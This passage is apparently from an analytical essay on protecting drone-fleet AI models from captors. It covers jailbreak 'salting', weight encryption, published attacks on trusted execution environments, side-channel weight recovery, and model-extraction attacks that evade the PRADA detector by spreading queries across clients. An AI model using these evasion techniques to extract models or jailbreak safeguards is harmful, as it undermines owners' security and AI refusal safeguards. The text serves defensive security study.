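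Language models are much more expensive to train from scratch, so an inexpensive way to make the copies differ matters even more. *Locking it down* (Vörös, 2025) describes one method, developed at the security company Sophos and borrowed from password storage. Websites store passwords in scrambled form, but a thief can prepare a table of common passwords and their scrambled versions. A website can make the table useless by adding a different random value, called a salt, to each password before scrambling it.

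Vörös wanted to do the same to jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a language model to comply with a request it should refuse. Many companies build products on the same few models, so an attacker can prepare a jailbreak once and use it on all of those products.

A model's internal numbers differ consistently between harmful and harmless requests. The average difference is called the refusal direction, and a jailbreak can work by shifting a harmful request's numbers along this direction so that they resemble those of a harmless one. Salting trains the model a little further so that it still refuses harmful requests but relies less on the original direction.

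Vörös tested salting on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B, using 300 jailbreaks for each that had all worked on the unmodified model. After salting, 2.75 per cent still worked on LLaMA and 1.35 per cent on Vicuna. Ordinary further training or changed instructions left about 40 to 60 per cent working on LLaMA. Salting did not noticeably lower either model's score on a general knowledge test.

These are good results against a stored list of jailbreaks, but a captor would have a salted copy and could use it to develop new jailbreaks. Vörös doesn't report trying this, or testing whether a jailbreak developed on one salted copy works on another. The training he describes pushes a model away from its original refusal direction without specifying a different new direction for each copy. He suspects it effectively reverses the direction. If it did so in every copy, they might share a new weakness.

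Salting is therefore closer to replacing a leaked model than to giving each machine its own. Even as a replacement, it has passed only an easy test, because Vörös does not report testing it against newly written attacks, such as those from the model that Yin and colleagues trained.

### What variety costs

An owner with one model can put all his testing into it, and whatever he learns applies to every machine. With many models, he has to test each one or accept some uncertainty. The separately trained traffic-sign models in the study by Zhang and colleagues had an average accuracy of 95.8 per cent, with a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points. If their accuracy follows a bell curve, about one in forty would be below 92.4 per cent. Copies with different attractors varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points.

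Accuracy is quick to measure, but a rare and dangerous fault may take weeks of trials to find. If the owner tested a random sample of 300 models and found no sign of the fault, he could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of all the models had it. A fleet of 1,000 could still contain several faulty machines, and he wouldn't know which.

Different models may also cooperate less predictably. If two drones each misread 5 per cent of images and their mistakes are independent, one will be right and the other wrong on 9.5 per cent of images (2 × 0.05 × 0.95). Identical drones always agree when they receive the same image, but this comparison can exaggerate the problem, because drones in different places see different images and would sometimes disagree anyway. A disagreement can also expose a mistake that identical copies would all have made. None of these studies measured how well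 varied copies work together.

Variety also gives an enemy more weaknesses to look for. If each of eight models independently has a 10 per cent chance of a particularly bad flaw, there is a 57 per cent chance that at least one has one (1 − 0.9⁸). Variety therefore suits an owner who mainly fears losing most of the fleet at once, but not one who must prevent every failure, for example because every machine holds the same password.

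The main advantage of identical copies is that the same repair works on all of them. Zhang and colleagues' traffic-sign models would each take up about 78 megabytes. Over a link that carries 1 million bits per second, an owner could broadcast one repaired model to the whole fleet in about ten minutes. Broadcasting eight different models would take about an hour and a half. If each of 1,000 machines had its own separately trained model, the owner would have to retrain them all and then spend more than seven days sending the repairs.

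Parameter rewriting avoids most of this delay. The owner could repair the original model and broadcast it once, and each machine could combine it with its own small added program. But this works only because every copy contains the same original model, and a captor who could read the weights would attack that model. Parameter rewriting, the least resource-intensive way to make copies differ, therefore depends on keeping the weights hidden even after the enemy has the machine.

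## Encrypting the weights

Encryption can hide the weights from someone who has the machine, but only while the machine isn't using them. To run the model, the processor must first decrypt the weights with a key. (It is possible to compute directly on encrypted numbers, but the methods are much too slow for a drone that has to react within a fraction of a second.) Cylance encrypted its antivirus model, but outsiders read it anyway because the key was on every customer's computer. How much a captor can learn depends on where the key is when he takes the machine and how well the hardware protects it.

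### A machine that is switched off

On a switched-off drone, the weights are in a storage chip. If the owner encrypted them with a 128-bit key and keeps the key somewhere else, the captor can't use them, since nobody can try 2¹²⁸ keys. But a drone that can start without help must carry the key or whatever it needs to obtain the key. A ground crew could instead load the key before each flight into memory that loses its contents without power. A drone that lost power when it was shot down would then no longer hold the key, but one whose computer restarted in mid-air could no longer decrypt its model.

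Sound encryption doesn't protect data if the hardware that guards the key is flawed. On many laptops, a security component releases the key when the owner types a short PIN. According to Tom's Hardware's *AMD and Winbond vulnerabilities let attackers brute-force BitLocker PINs*, after 32 wrong guesses the laptop allows only one more every ten minutes, so trying all million six-digit PINs would take 19 years. Researchers at Technische Universität Berlin found ways to stop many computers from counting the wrong guesses correctly, which cut the time to 20 days without any need to break the encryption. On machines with vulnerable Winbond chips, the only remedy is to replace the chip.

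### A machine that is running

Once a machine is running, the weights are also in its working memory, and a captor can tap the connections to the memory chips. A trusted execution environment defends against this. It is a part of a processor that keeps data encrypted in memory and hidden even from whoever controls the rest of the machine. It can also produce an attestation, a signed report that the machine is genuine and is running the expected software, so an owner can send weights only to machines with a valid attestation.

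Intel sells this protection as SGX and TDX, AMD as SEV-SNP, and Nvidia as Confidential Computing. Cloud companies offer it so that customers don't have to trust the cloud's staff. Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) mentions that defence contractors use it.

Large models mostly run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), Nvidia's hardware encrypts the weights on their way to the GPU and between GPUs. But *CloakLM* (2026) points out that the weights are unencrypted inside the GPU's memory. The GPU needs them every time it runs the model, and decrypting them each time would slow it too much, so the hardware only controls which programs may read them.

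The memory in Nvidia's H100 is in the same package as the GPU, so a captor would probably have to open the package to tap it. Nvidia's *HCC Whitepaper v1.0* lists protection against devices attached to the H100's external connections as a goal, but excludes "sophisticated physical attacks".

### TEE.fail

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a small company disclosed an attack that affected all three makers' protections. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes the device they built, which sits between a server's processor and its memory and records the data passing between them. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. Theirs cost less than $1,000, using second-hand parts, and they say a hobbyist could build one.

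The device records only encrypted data, but the processors always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way. Suppose a location in memory holds either "yes" or "no". Someone who has seen the encrypted form of each, and knows which is which, can read every later value there without the key.

| Protection | What the researchers achieved |
|---|---|
| Intel SGX and TDX | Recovered a key for signing attestations from a fully updated machine |
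| AMD SEV-SNP | Recovered signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine |
| Nvidia Confidential Computing | Passed off another computer's attestation as their own and ran work with no protection |

The TEE.fail attack recovered keys, not weights. Intel's notice about it, *TEE.fail* (2025), describes the method as a dictionary for data with few possible values. A block of weights has far too many possible values, so the method probably wouldn't read out a model directly. But a captor with a stolen attestation key could forge proof that a machine was genuine. If the owner responded to a capture by sending new weights to every machine that could provide this proof, the captor could receive them too.

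Intel's notice lists three generations of its Xeon server processors and repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also puts them out of scope and states that AMD plans no mitigations. Excluding these attacks is reasonable for a cloud company's data centre, which has guards and locked doors, but not for a captured drone, which has neither.

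### A separate key for each machine

If an owner encrypted each machine's weights with a different key, a captor who extracted one key couldn't use it to read another machine's storage. But he wouldn't need to, because he could already decrypt the same weights on the first machine.

Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this problem on Secret, a blockchain system worth about $57 million and designed to keep its users' data private. Each computer that runs Secret keeps a copy of the same master key inside a trusted execution environment. The researchers extracted one computer's private key, used it to obtain the master key, and could then break the confidentiality of the whole network.

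Each captured machine also gives the enemy another chance to extract the weights. If the hardware defeats 95 per cent of attempts, and each attempt is independent, an enemy with 50 machines has a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). Separate keys are much more useful if the owner has also trained separate models, since each key then protects different weights.

### Newer attacks and few fixes

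Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot change the memory encryption on its current processors with an update, and Sakurai (2026) writes in *TEE Anchor* that waiting for a robust hardware fix is not realistic in 2026. An earlier version of SGX, for ordinary computers, encrypted data differently each time it wrote to memory. Sakurai writes that this version resisted such attacks but that Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow. The older design could protect up to 512 megabytes, while the newer one was meant to protect a terabyte. A drone might not need the larger capacity, since each of the traffic-sign models mentioned earlier takes up about 78 megabytes and would have fit in the older design.

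Researchers have since found a cheaper and more powerful attack, described in *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026). They built a device from $159 worth of parts, not counting labour. It makes a server keep using out-of-date memory contents, which still decrypt correctly. In Intel TDX's default mode, they could read a protected virtual machine's memory unencrypted, which would include any weights stored there. A stricter mode prevents this but not forged attestations. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the effect on AMD's protection is more limited, and that both companies again consider the attack outside their threat models.

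Other attacks need no special device, so an owner who worries only about someone opening the case would miss them. *Mior* (2026) describes how software alone can read and alter memory that SEV-SNP is meant to protect. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes using software to extract a root secret from one generation of AMD's server processors.

Chip makers sometimes release fixes for attacks they consider out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists fixes from December 2025 for an attack that required physical access. An update could fix this flaw because it was in the firmware, whereas the memory encryption is built into the circuits.

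AMD has also announced chips for defence systems and other customers who do expect physical attacks. According to TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, each chip has a second piece of silicon bonded to its back that monitors for tampering, and the chip won't start if someone removes that piece. AMD warns that "tamper-resistant" does not mean "tamper-proof". Samples are due in the second half of 2027, so outsiders can't test the protection before then.

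### Weights from a chip's emissions

Many drones carry small embedded chips instead of server processors. A chip's power use and electromagnetic emissions vary slightly with the numbers it handles. Encrypting its memory doesn't remove these variations, because they occur when the chip calculates with the decrypted weights.

*CSI Neural Network* (2018) measured the emissions of two small processors, the Atmel ATmega328P and the ARM Cortex-M3, as they ran neural networks. The survey *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks* (2021) reports that the weights recovered from these measurements had errors only at the third decimal place.

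Errors this small would rarely protect the fleet. Suppose an attacker recovers the first toy model, whose score is 2a − b, with an error of 0.005 in each coefficient. At his chosen point, (0.6, 1.4), his estimate of the score is off by at most 0.01 (0.005 × 0.6 + 0.005 × 1.4). The true score is −0.2, so his estimate is still negative and the attack still works. The signs of the gradient are also unchanged.

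It is harder to say how well this would work on a current drone. The time needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights, and specialised AI chips process many weights at once, which makes their effects harder to separate. The survey lists recoveries from programmable chips, but several required the attacker to already know the network's architecture or the circuit's design. More recently, *Guess My Weight* (2026) recovered a weight from power measurements using only a few hundred recordings, in the setting it tested.

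### If the seal holds

Even if the hardware resists all of this, the captor still has black-box access to a working drone. In the traffic-sign tests, that access was almost always enough to fool the attacker's own copy. If the drone processes 30 pictures a second, 10,000 trials take less than six minutes, and a million take a little over nine hours.

Encrypting the weights does slow the captor down, because he can't copy the model to a hundred computers and run trials in parallel. He may also have to infer the model's decision from which way the drone turns. He might therefore train an imitation on the drone's answers, a method called model extraction. *PRADA* (2018) found that this works even when the model gives only its answers, without probabilities.

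### Copying a model without capturing it

If a model answers queries over a network, an enemy may be able to copy it without capturing a machine. *AI Model Extraction Attacks* (Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026) studies this danger for military command systems, in which many machines may send queries to a shared model. Most of the team worked at the defence company Thales in Germany.

They tested the defence proposed in *PRADA*, which goes by the same name. It examines how one client's queries are distributed and raises an alarm if the pattern is unlike that of ordinary use. An attacker trying to copy a model tends to send artificial inputs that explore it systematically, and these form an unusual pattern. The researchers simulated an attacker with 2,500 queries and a model that reads handwritten digits:

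| Clients sending the attack | What the defence examines | Attack queries flagged | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each client separately | 46.2 per cent | 100 per cent |
| 400 | Each client separately | 0 per cent | None |
| 400 | All clients together | 83.1 per cent | 100 per cent |
| 400, with 99 per cent harmless queries mixed in | All clients together | 99.3 per cent | 1.0 per cent |

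The defence checks a client's queries only after the client has sent 50, and each of the 400 clients sent only six or seven. The attacker could have kept every client below 50 queries with just 52 clients.

Examining all the clients together exposed the attack again, until the attacker hid it among harmless queries, which would take about 250,000 queries in total. The defence then flagged nearly everything, so its alarms no longer identified the attack. But the simulated attacker sent the harmless queries from his own clients, so even the false alarms were about his clients. The 1 per cent figure therefore understates how well the defence worked in the simulation. On a real network, friendly machines would also send queries, and the owner would not know which machines to disconnect.

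Schwarzer and colleagues argue that other defences that judge clients separately have the same weakness, but they tested only PRADA. They also don't report how closely the copied model matched the original. The experiment is good evidence that an attacker can send enough queries unnoticed, but weaker evidence that he would get a useful copy of a military model. He would also need dozens of clients that the network accepted, which could mean breaking into dozens of military machines.

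### Limiting queries

A server can limit how many queries each client sends, but a drone has to query its own model constantly. If it processes 30 pictures a second, it makes 108,000 queries in an hour of flight. If it shut down after 10,000 queries, to stop a captor from finding an attack, it would fly for less than six minutes.

The owner could renew the limit by radio, but an enemy could then ground the drone by jamming the signal. The limit also depends on a counter that the captor can't reset, and the Berlin researchers defeated a counter of this kind in ordinary laptops.

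### Requiring permission

A drone could instead stop working unless it had recent permission from headquarters. Sakurai proposes that an organisation vouch for its own machines by signing a certificate for the unique identifier in each machine's processor. Other machines check the certificate along with the usual attestation, and the extra check takes about 5 milliseconds. The organisation can withdraw a certificate without waiting for the chip's maker, so it could stop sending new weights to a captured machine even if the captor had stolen the machine's attestation key.

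Sakurai's design assumes that the enemy can't physically reach the organisation's machines, so it doesn't cover a capture until the owner notices the loss and withdraws the certificate. Jamming could then stop news of the withdrawal from reaching the rest of the fleet, which would keep trusting the captured drone. The captor could also keep the drone in a room that blocks radio signals, so it never receives an order to stop.

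Permission therefore has to expire without any message. If it lasts five minutes, a captor gets at most 9,000 trials at 30 pictures a second, but the enemy can stop the whole fleet by jamming it for five minutes. Extending permission to a day lets the fleet survive a day of jamming but gives a captor up to 2.6 million trials. An owner whose enemy can both capture and jam drones has no good choice of duration. The drone also needs a clock the captor can't stop or turn back.

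### Erasing the key

Erasing the key is the response to capture that best withstands jamming, because a drone can do it without contacting anyone. The drone only has to erase the 16 bytes of a 128-bit key to make the encrypted weights useless. Nvidia's H100 already loses its temporary keys when it resets, and TechRadar mentions a shield from 2017 that typically triggers erasure when someone disturbs it.

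To erase its key on capture, a drone has to detect that it has been captured. A net might hold it without damaging it or triggering its tamper sensors. If the owner makes the sensors more sensitive, a hard landing could erase the key of a drone that is still in friendly hands. That drone then needs a new key, which jamming may block. If 1 per cent of a fleet of 1,000 drones erase their keys by mistake each day, the owner temporarily loses the use of 10 drones a day.

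The owner could also have each drone erase its key after losing contact for a certain time, but this rule would itself be a weakness shared by all the copies. The enemy could disable every drone in range by jamming them for long enough, without capturing one or finding an adversarial input.

### Keeping the model on a server

The owner could also keep the model on a server and have the drones send their pictures to it. A captor would then get no weights, and the owner could disconnect a missing drone as soon as he noticed the loss. Until then, the captor could query the server through the drone, and an enemy with access to several clients could try to copy the model as in the Thales study.

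This option needs the most communication. If each drone sends 5 million bits of video a second, 1,000 drones send 5 billion, and the server's answers have to arrive quickly enough to be useful. When the enemy jams the link, the drones can't recognise anything.

To avoid this, the owner could give each drone a smaller model to use when it loses contact. But he would have to train it separately, because Hong and colleagues found that an attacker who has a small version of a server's model can fool the large one much more easily. The enemy could also jam the fleet whenever he chose, forcing it to rely on the small model, the one he can capture and study.
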